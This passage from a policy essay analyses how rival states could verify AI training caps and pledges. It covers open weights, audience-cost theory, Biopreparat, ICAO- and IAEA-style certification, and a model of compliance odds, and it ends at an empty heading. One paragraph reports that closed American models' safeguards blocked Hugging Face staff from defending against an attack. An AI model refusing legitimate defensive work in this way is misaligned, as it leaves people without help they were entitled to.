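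A limit on new chips also doesn't affect existing ones. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. Epoch counted the equivalent of 15.7 million H100 chips worldwide in December 2025, and 18% of those would be about 2.8 million, or 140 times the number in the example. American companies own many of them, and much of the rest is in friendly countries, so an agreement should bring those countries in early. MIRI expects chips in countries outside the agreement to wear out or become obsolete, which will take years.

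If persuasion failed, MIRI's plan would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure or disabling of hardware. That threat might deter a small state, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start the kind of conflict the agreement was meant to prevent, so B should not count on A to do it.

### What restricting openness would cost

The best recent argument for open weights comes from the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his staff first tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They used an open-weight Chinese model instead, as Roytburg reports. A list of approved defenders would help in some cases, but a company under attack may not be on it.

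Delangue also argued that control of AI by a few companies and countries is a greater danger than powerful AI itself. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Both have interests here, since Hugging Face hosts open models and Pakistan has no frontier developer. Even so, a country whose hospitals and ministries depend on a foreign company's model has reason to worry that the company, or its government, will switch it off, as happened to allied users of Anthropic's models in June.

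Researchers would also lose evidence about how models are trained. Marin publishes its code, data and failed experiments during training, and it publicly predicted its model's final score. Outsiders can check that prediction, but they have to take a closed laboratory's account of its training largely on trust.

Analysts disagree about how much harm open weights have done so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, replies that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. He had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic's Mythos model had leaked in April, because GLM-5.3 was about as capable and little had changed in the month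 after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities followed in October. Lambert largely kept to his view but admitted he was nervous about it.

His evidence is a good reason not to ban the current generation of open-weight models. It is a weaker reason to let companies publish whatever they train next, because a government can have a closed model switched off if it turns out to have misjudged it, but not an open one. Testing models before release, and normally allowing publication, would preserve most of the benefits of openness. Users would wait somewhat longer for new models, and smaller developers would need help paying for the tests.

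### What A can still promise

The simplest option for A is to promise only what it controls. It could pledge that no company under its jurisdiction will train above the cap or publish an untested frontier model, without guaranteeing that nobody in A will have such a capability. This pledge gets no harder to keep as training costs fall, but it is worth less to B each year because more of the danger comes from people it does not cover.

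The parties can also set the cap well above the uncontrolled level, meaning the largest run that could plausibly take place without any government being able to stop it. In late 2026, a cap of 10²⁶ operations is about 200 times Covenant's 5 × 10²³. That margin shrinks as decentralized runs grow and training methods improve. If the runs grow fivefold a year and the computing needed for a given capability halves each year, then in about 2.3 years a network could produce what takes 10²⁶ operations today. If the runs grow 20-fold a year, it could do so in 1.4 years. Lowering the cap to keep up with better training methods would bring it closer to the uncontrolled level.

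Rules on release should remain effective somewhat longer. The strongest open-weight models still come from companies that their governments can identify, such as Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon. As costs fall, more developers will be able to train comparable models, and officials will have to monitor more companies. The rules need to depend on what a model can do, because a threshold based on the number of operations used in training would miss a small model trained by a better method. In the United States, the rules would also have to survive a free-speech challenge, and no court has settled whether model parameters count as speech.

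Limits on chips work best against the largest training runs. The 2025 draft would monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, and each Covenant participant needed eight newer chips, which together are slightly above that threshold. Lower costs would eventually push useful training below any threshold officials could enforce. Chip limits are even less effective against people who only want to run a published model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

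A and B should probably combine a high cap with tests before release, and measure the uncontrolled level every year. They also need to agree on what to do when the margin runs out. Some governments believe it already has for hacking. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States and four allies, which he reads as an admission that they can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users. The agencies told organisations to prepare, and an agreement could require its parties to do the same, for instance by sharing newly found vulnerabilities and fixing public systems before the next open-weight model arrives.

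## Whether open societies or controlling states make more credible promises

Country B may have to decide whether to believe A's pledge before A has enforced a cap, so it may judge A by its political system. An open society has competitive elections, independent courts and a press that the government does not run. The leaders of a controlling state face none of these and can give orders to almost any organisation. Scholars have long disagreed about which kind of state keeps its word better. Most of their evidence concerns military threats and alliances, so it applies only loosely to a promise about companies.

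### The case for open societies

One argument relies on audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home if they commit themselves in public and then back down. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest in which two leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does more damage the longer the public confrontation lasts. The leader with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to give way, so the other side can take that leader's escalation more seriously. Fearon therefore expected democracies to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states. By the same logic, a president who announced a cap on AI training and then let the army exceed it would give the opposition a campaign issue.

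Democratic institutions may also make a commitment slow and difficult to abandon. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that military alliances between democracies lasted longer than other alliances. Lipson, in *Reliable Partners* (2003), attributes the reliability of democracies' promises to constitutional rules, independent officials and politics that outsiders can observe. He accepts that this openness weakens democracies in bargaining, because they cannot easily bluff, but thinks it makes their promises more believable.

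The alliance evidence is less helpful for an agreement between the United States and China, because Gaubatz found the extra durability only where both partners were democracies. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, doubt that durability shows reliability. In their view, democracies gain the most from formal commitments, possibly because their promises are less credible without them. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, conclude that geopolitical circumstances and opportunities to renege matter more than domestic institutions.

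Finally, courts, newspapers and whistleblowers can expose cheating. President Nixon ordered the destruction of America's biological weapons and toxins in 1969 and 1970, but the CIA kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in a Washington laboratory. The agency found it in 1975, while a Senate committee was investigating the CIA, and its director had to explain it at a public hearing. The violation took five years to come out, but any foreign government could then read about it in the newspapers.

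### The case for controlling states

The argument for controlling states is that fewer people can obstruct the government. If an American order to stop a training run needs a regulator, a judge, a state government and a cloud provider to cooperate, and each does so 90% of the time, the order succeeds about 66% of the time. A leader who can command all four should do better and act sooner. Leaders who cannot lose an election can also make plans that outlast a presidential term. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Enemies Become Friends*, an extract from a book by Charles Kupchan, argues that non-democracies can be reliable contributors to international stability.

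Giving orders quickly helps only if leaders know who should receive them, and Beijing's trouble with cryptocurrency miners shows that they may not. The powers that let leaders stop a disobedient company also let them order an obedient one to break the cap and silence its staff.

### What leaders pay for a broken promise

Some autocrats have to answer to an audience too. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, points out that most autocrats depend on powerful colleagues who can remove them. Soviet officials ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the KGB, which he did not control. Weeks argues that an autocrat faces audience costs if such colleagues can organise against him, if they disapprove of leaders who back down, and if foreigners can see that they might act. "Personalist" rulers such as Saddam Hussein largely escape these costs because they control the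 secret police and fill high offices with their own followers.

Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by looking at whether the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. After adjusting for military power, distance and other factors, she estimated that targets responded about 27% of the time when the challenger was an established democracy and about as often when it was a single-party state. The figure was 48% for personalist regimes and 44% for new democracies. If targets resist less when they believe a threat, single-party states were about as credible as established democracies. Weeks left the credibility of treaty promises to later research.

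It is hard to say where the two countries would fall in Weeks's classification today. Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits in 2018 and has removed many senior generals, so China looks more personalist than it did in the 1990s. Saunders and Hyde (2025) argue in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order* that the United States, even if it remains a democracy, now effectively has the foreign policy of a personalist regime. That may go too far, since an American court ruled against the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic in August 2026. But courts interfere less with foreign policy than with the treatment of a domestic company. B should not assume that either country still has the advantage Weeks found.

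Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, doubt that audience costs matter much anywhere. They found hardly any evidence of them in crises since 1945. Leaders usually made threats too vague to commit them to a specific action. Voters cared more about the policy than about the leader's consistency, and they cared about national honour whether or not the leader had made a threat. Authoritarian opponents also did not understand the domestic costs as the theory requires.

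An AI treaty that capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations would avoid the problem of vagueness, because the cap is much more precise than most threats. Public opinion is the bigger difficulty. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public with dovish views punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Voters who wanted American companies to stay ahead might similarly forgive a president who broke the cap, or even reward him. Audience costs also cannot deter a company from a training run that no official knows about, and at most give leaders a reason to hire more inspectors.

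### Elections and silent reversals

The most obvious weakness of a democracy's promise is that voters can elect a leader who opposes it. In 2015 the United States and five other powers reached an agreement with Iran on its nuclear programme. President Trump, who had campaigned against the agreement, withdrew the United States in May 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the agreement's limits.

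The credibility of a promise depends heavily on its legal form. In practice, an American president can withdraw even from a treaty without a Senate vote, as George W. Bush did in 2002 with the treaty limiting missile defences. But a president cannot repeal a statute, so a cap that Congress wrote into law would probably survive a change of president better than one made by executive agreement.

Controlling states change policy without elections. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. China denies such theft and has never announced that it was abandoning the promise. Trump, by contrast, announced on television that he was leaving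 the Iran agreement. An open society may break its promises more often after elections, but its partners usually find out quickly and can respond.

New leaders can also make agreements possible. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman argues that leadership changes and social unrest create uncertainty, which can persuade a rival to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

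### Biopreparat

The worst precedent for trusting a controlling state is Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation that looked like a civilian company. The Soviet Union was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans developing and producing such weapons. It had set up Biopreparat about a year earlier, officially to make vaccines and other medicines, but many of Biopreparat's institutes secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its first deputy director, later put its staff at about 30,000.

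The convention had no inspectors, and outsiders had only scattered clues. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. Western governments began to grasp the scale of Biopreparat only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American and British experts visited four sites in January 1991, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

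Biopreparat was under Moscow's control and did what the state wanted, so this was voluntary defection through a proxy, on a far larger scale than the CIA's 11 grams. If B had judged the Soviet Union by how well it could command its organisations, it would have rated the Soviet promise as highly credible.

The programme ran for about 15 years before a senior insider told a foreign government about it. Alibek put its staff at 30,000, which implies up to 450,000 person-years of work. If each employee had had even a one-in-10,000 chance per year of giving foreigners a convincing account, the programme at full size would have had a 95% chance of exposure within a year. The secrecy succeeded partly because many employees did not know the real purpose of their work.

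Even in an open society, whistleblowers and a free press are much less likely to expose a small team's hidden training run than a large programme that lasts for years. Suppose 100 people know about a run that lasts 150 days, and each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it. The chance that anyone reports it before it ends is only about 34%.

Openness persuaded at least one adversary. Alibek had believed that the United States had a secret programme like his own. In December 1991 he toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and became convinced that it did not. By his own account, his superiors still wanted a report saying that the American programme existed.

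### Would AI rules bind only Americans?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to behave as the Soviet Union did. In their view, AI rules would be "obeyed, more or less, in the United States" because of the rule of law, while the Communist Party would make sure nobody obeyed them in China. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in advanced models and chips and could catch up by cheating while others slowed down. They recommend rejecting any agreement, denying China advanced chips and developing AI as fast as possible.

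Biopreparat supports their point about Soviet arms control. Their other precedent, Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, fits badly because Germany was a democracy when much of its secret rearmament began. An open society can evidently uncover its own violation and still continue it. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* exposed the German army's cooperation with the Soviet Union, and the government fell after a debate in parliament. The cooperation continued anyway, and in 1931 a court convicted the editor Carl von Ossietzky over an article about secret military aviation.

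Dodge and Hochberg's article also contains evidence against their view of American obedience. They report that the Commerce Department rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era limit on chip exports, in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect. They also call enforcement of existing chip controls leaky, citing a case in which Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro, two American server makers, about the destination of servers with restricted chips. For China, they offer a plausible motive and a record of evading trade rules, but no case in which Beijing adopted a limit on AI and then helped its companies ignore it. China would also lose any gain from slowing a rival if that rival caught it cheating and left the agreement.

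They also object that inspections and ceilings cannot work for AI because computing time, model weights and engineers are so hard to observe. Yet their own policy would impose strict controls on chips, including those already in use, which would require much the same tracking as enforcing a cap. They cite the strategist Colin Gray's view that meaningful arms control between adversaries is politically impossible. But an analysis in War on the Rocks, which looks beyond US–Russian agreements, finds that arms control is possible even when geopolitics are tense.

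Beijing also has doubts about American companies. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, and the presence of its engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override national security. A former NSA director had also joined OpenAI's board. On this view, American laboratories would obey a cap only until their government privately asked one of them not to. The Cairo Review considers this reading incomplete, along with the American belief that Beijing has effectively nationalised its laboratories. It adds that there is no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry.

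The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Dodge is a scholar, complains that Washington typically keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If so, American promises are unusually dependable, somewhat to the United States' disadvantage. But Washington does sometimes withdraw. It publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and left the treaty in 2019.

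### When openness is dangerous

With enough monitoring, B would not need to trust A. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to arms control because the access that proves a state's compliance can also reveal how to attack or out-arm it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

Their model gives a condition for A to keep an agreement. Let *p* be the chance that A's cheating succeeds in a given period, and *q* the chance that B detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *R* is the most B can offer A for complying, *G* is A's gain from success compared with being caught, and *c* is the cost of cheating. Leaving out the discount for delay, A complies if:

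(*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) × *R* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*

The left side is the reward A expects to lose, either because its success becomes obvious or because B catches A first. If *p* is 0.2, *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 2, the right side is 6, and B needs at least a 50% chance of detection. B may need a higher chance for AI, because successful cheating becomes known at once in this model, whereas A could keep a forbidden AI system secret.

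If inspections revealed only whether A was complying, A could admit more inspectors until *q* was high enough to make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But suppose any inspections that caught more than 40% of attempts to cheat would also expose so many secrets that B would rather exploit them than keep the agreement. Then no level of inspection would satisfy both sides.

Iraq was in this position after the Gulf War of 1991. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. It had other reasons to fear inspections, because the office that hid the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as a sign of hidden weapons, with some reason, since Iraq had concealed most of its biological programme until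 Saddam's son-in-law defected. Similarly, if China refused intrusive inspections of its data centres, B could not tell from the refusal alone whether China was cheating or protecting other secrets.

Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer for a country with a free press, where civilian firms run the sites, than for a secretive one whose army runs them. Most American AI data centres belong to civilian firms, which should make inspecting them safer. But as these firms take on more military and intelligence work, their data centres will hold more secrets alongside the commercial jobs. Both governments could reduce the risk of exposing secrets by moving classified work to separate buildings, though each would then want assurance about what the other did there.

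Better technology can also ease the trade-off. In the 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such visits itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. For AI, a meter that recorded a data centre's chip-hours and electricity use without copying customers' data might serve a similar purpose.

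### Promises each system can make

An open society can promise more credibly than a controlling state that it will not run a huge secret programme for many years. It can also credibly promise to follow a procedure, such as licensing laboratories and publishing inspection results, because outsiders can read the law, the budget and the court cases. It is less credible when it promises that a policy will survive the next election, or that officials will stop a company within days even if the company sues. Congress could strengthen both of these weaker promises by passing a statute that includes the power to suspend training runs immediately.

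A controlling state is better placed than an open society to promise quick, visible action against a named target, such as closing a data centre or holding chips at the border. The other country can see whether the action happened without knowing why officials obeyed. A controlling state will find it much harder to show that it has no secret government programme, or that no local official is hiding a company. To believe either claim, the other country would need inspectors on the ground, whom a secretive government is especially reluctant to admit.

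An agreement between the United States and China could therefore require more legislation from Washington and more physical access from Beijing. Beijing would surely object to admitting more foreign inspectors than Washington did. Equal numbers of inspectors would be easier to negotiate and would still help the United States more than China, because China can already learn much about American data centres from company filings, court records and the press.

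## Auditing a government's oversight instead of each company

B would need many inspectors to visit every large data centre in A, and A would fear that they would learn its secrets. A less intrusive option is jurisdictional certification, in which an outside body judges whether a state's oversight of its companies meets an agreed standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states in this way and leave the companies to their national regulators.

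### Certificates tied to trade

To earn a certificate, a state might have to license training runs above a threshold such as 10²⁴ operations, the firms that run them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed firms and would have to report any customer training a frontier model.

Other states would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to sell that country chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade rules a condition of certification. This would reverse the usual problem of finding the political will to punish a violator, because a government that didn't punish one could lose its own certification. The scheme's weakness is that if a very large market left, others might follow.

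Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes enforcing compliance through access to chips alone. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import large numbers of advanced chips only after an international agency found that it complied with agreed safeguards. This looks easier to enforce than a ban on AI products, because customs officers can recognise a shipment of chips but can hardly tell which models helped design a car. Chips also go out of date quickly, so a state that lost its certification would soon feel the effects. The agency would also monitor individual facilities and might eventually inspect them.

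The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so a certificate would give B no information about a run that A's defence ministry had ordered for itself.

### One certification from start to finish

Suppose A applies for a certificate. It has 40 licensed data centres, and its law requires officials to inspect each four times a year.

The auditors start with the law, which they can review remotely. They check that it binds A's own ministries, gives inspectors access and allows officials to suspend a run immediately.

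Next, the auditors look at staffing. A's law implies 160 inspections a year. If each takes 20 working days of staff time, including the report, the ministry needs 3,200 working days, or 16 inspectors who each work 200 days a year. A ministry with six inspectors cannot be following its own plan. The auditors also ask whether the inspectors can interpret a job log and how many have left to work for the laboratories.

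The auditors then draw 20 of the year's 160 inspection files at random. If a quarter of the inspections never took place, the chance that the sample includes none of them is less than 1%. The auditors also trace what happened after each problem recorded in the sampled files. If an inspector found 500 unregistered chips in March, the file should show who had to explain them, by what date, and what officials did after that deadline.

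Finally, the auditors choose a few data centres at short notice and watch A's inspectors at work. They get electricity readings directly from the grid company and compare them with the inspectors' figures. They could also stage a drill with a cooperative laboratory and time how long the ministry takes to stop a job. They can do all of this without seeing a model's parameters or training code, which is the main attraction for a government with secrets to protect.

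### How aviation, finance and nuclear auditors grade states

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors ask up to 790 questions, and a state's score is the percentage of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily. The world average was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* breaks down the scores for earlier years.

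| What the auditors assess | World average, 2014 | World average, 2024 | West and Central Africa, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Surveillance of licence holders | 58.6% | 63.1% | 48.5% |
| Resolution of safety issues | 55.1% | 57.1% | 35.7% |

States are much better at passing laws than at fixing the problems their inspectors find. West and Central African states score above the world average on legislation, but their score for resolving safety issues is 47 points below their legislation score. Enforcement also improves slowly. In ten years the world average for resolving safety issues rose by two points, while the average for qualified staff rose by almost 15.

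The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, grades a country's laws separately from their results. It assesses results using 11 outcomes and four grades. A country with "moderate" effectiveness still needs major improvements, according to a business guide from the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission. In FATF's previous round of reviews, about 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% scored well on effectiveness, the trade publication CoinGeek reported. FATF published the first two reports of a new round in December 2025, so it is too early to say whether the gap has narrowed.

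FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and checks their reforms in person before removing them from it. The chemical weapons figures, by contrast, rely on self-reports. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023. In June 2026 FATF decided that Bulgaria had substantially completed its plan, but still wanted to visit to verify that the reforms had begun and would last.

Nuclear safeguards start with a government's own accounts. The usual agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires a state to keep a national record of its nuclear material, which the agency's inspectors check with their own measurements. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 15 should have 105 left. If inspectors find 104, someone has to explain the missing kilogram. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a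 bomb.

For 2022, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 74 of the 134 states that had accepted its fuller inspection rules. For the other 60, it could draw that conclusion only about the material they had declared. The distinction matters because Iraq's declared material passed inspection in the 1980s while the country was secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. An AI ministry could likewise keep perfect records of the data centres it licenses while not knowing that an unlicensed one exists.

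Of the three systems, the nuclear one is the best model for an AI cap, because the inspectors take their own measurements. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared its work to inspecting a lift. People might trust an inspection sign less if it said the building's owner had done the inspection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The United States scored 91 in ICAO's 2007 audit, when the world average was 56, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *U.S. Aviation System Shines in ICAO Audit* (2008). In March 2017 its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the Boeing 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

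In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The FAA had delegated much of the work of checking the aircraft to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. During development Boeing made MCAS more powerful, and the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not know about the change. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those officials.

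The 2007 audit could not have caught this failure, because it took place ten years before the FAA certified the aircraft, but a later audit might have missed it too. ICAO lets states delegate oversight work, although they remain responsible for it. A regulator with a sound written procedure for supervising its delegates could therefore score well even if it supervised them poorly in practice. The scoring also dilutes serious faults. With 790 applicable questions, a state that failed only the most important one would still score 99.9%. ICAO partly addresses this by calculating a separate score for its priority questions.

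ICAO audited the United States again in July 2024, six months after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The country scored 89.08%, with no significant safety concerns, according to the FAA's *Safety*. The Air Current called the lack of such concerns a win for the FAA, which was under heavy scrutiny over its supervision of Boeing. The FAA says it now delegates less to manufacturers and supervises them more closely. Even so, ICAO's presentation *USOAP Audit of the United States* lists 74 organisations with delegated authority in June 2024.

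The American score was still meaningful, since flying in the United States was very safe by any historical standard. But the score measured the system as a whole, and B would be worried about one failure at one company.

Like the FAA, an AI ministry would be tempted to delegate oversight to the companies, because they employ most of the people who understand the product. Auditors could test for this by picking figures from inspection files, such as the chip-hours a laboratory used in May, and asking who measured them. If it was always an employee of the laboratory, A should fail the audit, however well it does on everything else.

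### Would Washington or Beijing accept a grade?

China and the United States already accept audits of their government oversight in aviation. China scored 90.19% in 2024, slightly more than the United States, according to ICAO's *USOAP-CMA Audit Experience Sharing by CAAC AGA Team* (2025). Both countries also belong to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and submit to its reviews of their controls on money laundering. They have good reasons to cooperate, because their airlines and banks want access to foreign markets and the auditors see few military secrets.

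Auditing governments' oversight would be harder for AI than for aviation. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI, and that some governments might use the monitoring to learn about a rival's best laboratories. Their proposal reduces this danger by having each government supervise its own companies. But the outside body would then learn only what the national regulator had found out, as in the case of the 737 MAX.

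Neither the United States nor China would pass the first stage of the audit today. The United States has no statute on training runs, and China's filing rules apply to services for the public. Belfield thinks a body without China is more likely because of hostility between the two countries, China's objections to American chip controls, and fears of Chinese espionage. Such a body might raise standards among American allies, but it would not help B if A and B are the United States and China.

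It is also unclear who would penalise either of them. Aviation penalties work well when a large market imposes them on a smaller country. The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating for more than two years, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until it restored the rating, according to Mexico News Daily's *US restores Mexico’s aviation safety rating to Category 1*. ICAO gave Thailand a "red flag" in 2015, when the country's score was 33.53%. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, and Thailand's score had reached 65.83% by May 2019, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT*.

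No country has that kind of power over the United States in AI. Nvidia is American, and Taiwan, which makes its most advanced chips, depends on American protection. A ban on buying American chips would be a weak penalty for China, since Washington already restricts those sales and Beijing has held up some of the purchases Washington allows. A bad grade also may not isolate a large country. ICAO (2025) listed Russia among six states with unresolved significant safety concerns at the end of 2024, but Russian airlines still fly to countries that accept them.

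A better approach could be for an AI agreement to let B act alone, as China's regulator did with the 737 MAX. It grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, two days before the FAA did, and needed no international ruling because the planes were flying in China's own airspace. Similarly, if A failed its audit, B could automatically gain the right to send inspectors to A's data centres, or A's cap could fall until A passed. Neither remedy would depend on a third country's willingness to confront Washington or Beijing.

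### Slow audits and fast companies

Almost 17 years passed between ICAO's last two audits of the United States, long enough for about 40 consecutive AI training runs of 150 days each. ICAO counted 36 audits in the three years to the end of 2024, not including smaller reviews. At that rate, it would need about 16 years to audit all 193 of its members, so such long gaps are hard to avoid.

A regulator can deteriorate in much less time. When ICAO compared repeat audits over ten years, scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15. Laws can change even faster. In 2024 FATF raised its rating of American rules on identifying companies' real owners, after Congress had required companies to report them. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the requirement. Officials enforcing a training cap would need those ownership records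 to discover that two cloud customers were really one laboratory.

States also know when the auditors are coming. American officials spent 18 months preparing for nine days of on-site work in 2024, and held mock audits. China began preparing in 2021, and its airport team alone produced or revised 40 documents. Some of this preparation is useful, since China says the new documents filled gaps in its rules. But the preparation also means the auditors see a regulator at its best. ICAO's *Insight* (2026) describes new training for more than 110 auditors, which covers how to tell a formal process from one that officials actually use. ICAO's new head of monitoring also wants to explore time limits on old results, though the organisation has made no decision.

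An AI certificate should expire after a year at most, and sooner if A changes its law, loses a court case over inspections or suffers a serious incident. Between visits, A could send the auditors monthly figures on inspections, registered chips and stop orders to compare with electricity and customs data. The IAEA similarly aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium, which is among the most dangerous material it monitors, within about a month.

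Audit deadlines also need to be firm. States asked to postpone about 30% of ICAO's aviation security audits between 2022 and 2024, often at a late stage. Most of these requests probably had innocent reasons, but a government with a hidden training run under way would also want a few more months. The certificate should therefore lapse on its expiry date even if A has asked the auditors to come later.

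## How much a rival should discount a pledge

An audit can show B how well A supervises its companies, but B still has to decide whether to restrain its own laboratories in return for A's promise. B can start by estimating the chance that nobody in A will break the cap. The numbers in this estimate and the calculations that follow are invented to show the reasoning.

### A rough estimate

Let *a* be the probability that A's government means to comply. Even if it does, each of *n* companies may break the cap in a given year with probability *p*. If the companies act independently, and a government that means to cheat always does so, the chance of a year without a violation is:

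*a* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *a* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.03. With six companies, the chance of a year without violations is about 75%. With thirty, it is about 36%, even though A's leaders are just as sincere and each company is just as law-abiding.

With thirty companies, certainty about A's good faith would raise the chance that the cap holds only from 36% to 40%, while better inspections that cut each company's risk from 3% to 1% would raise it to 67%. With only six companies, the two improvements would have about the same effect, raising the chance to 83% and 85% respectively. B should therefore give more weight to A's inspectors, and less to what A's leaders privately intend, as the number of companies that could break the cap grows.

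Long promises are riskier for the same reason. Six companies over five years have as many chances to break the cap as thirty companies in one year, so the chance of five years without a breach is again 36%. That figure assumes the government's aims stay the same. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, points out that a state's aims can shift when new people take office or when the same people change their minds. B should therefore use a lower *a* for later years.

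Whether 75% is good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose B gains one unit if both countries keep the cap and loses two if only B keeps it. B should then sign if the chance of compliance is above two-thirds. The pledge covering six companies meets that threshold, but the one covering thirty does not. If B could detect violations early enough to halve its loss, the threshold would fall to 50%. Fast detection can therefore make up for some lack of trust, but a pledge at 36% would still fall short.

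### Testing the assumptions

Companies' violations are probably linked, because the same inspectorate supervises all of them. Suppose the inspectorate works well in nine years out of ten, when each company has a 1% chance of breaking the cap, and collapses in the tenth, when each has a 21% chance. The average is still 3%, but with thirty companies the chance of a year without violations rises from 36% to 60%, because the violations are concentrated in the bad years. B should expect about six violations in a bad year. A single violation might be the first sign that the inspectorate has collapsed, so B should ask at once about the other companies.

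Companies also differ in size. If six of the thirty each have a 3% chance of breaking the cap and the other 24, which have far fewer chips, each have a 0.2% chance, the chance of a clean year is 71%. B can therefore concentrate on the largest companies for now. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, warn that this will get harder as dangerous capabilities come to require less computing, because more actors will be able to break an agreement. They expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden data centres. Satellites can reliably spot a site that uses more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, so a company that spread 20,000 chips over three sites might escape notice.

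B may not know how many companies to count, because Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of advanced AI chips have no known owner. The value of *p* is also uncertain, perhaps even to A. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games*, Iida (1996) formalized Putnam's argument and found that incomplete information about what domestic actors want is crucial to explaining why ratification fails. A government can misjudge its AI companies as easily as its legislature. If *p* is between 1% and 8%, the estimate for thirty companies ranges from 67% down to 7%. B should use a range like this, based on evidence about A's control over its companies.

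Finally, the formula counts every violation equally. A run that exceeds the cap by 4%, like the one in the original example, barely helps A more than a legal run would. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a better measure, which is how much a defection increases the defector's chance of winning the AI race. If only one violation in three mattered by that standard, the chance of a year without a serious one would be 67% with thirty companies. But a small violation can still be evidence of something larger.

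### What one violation reveals

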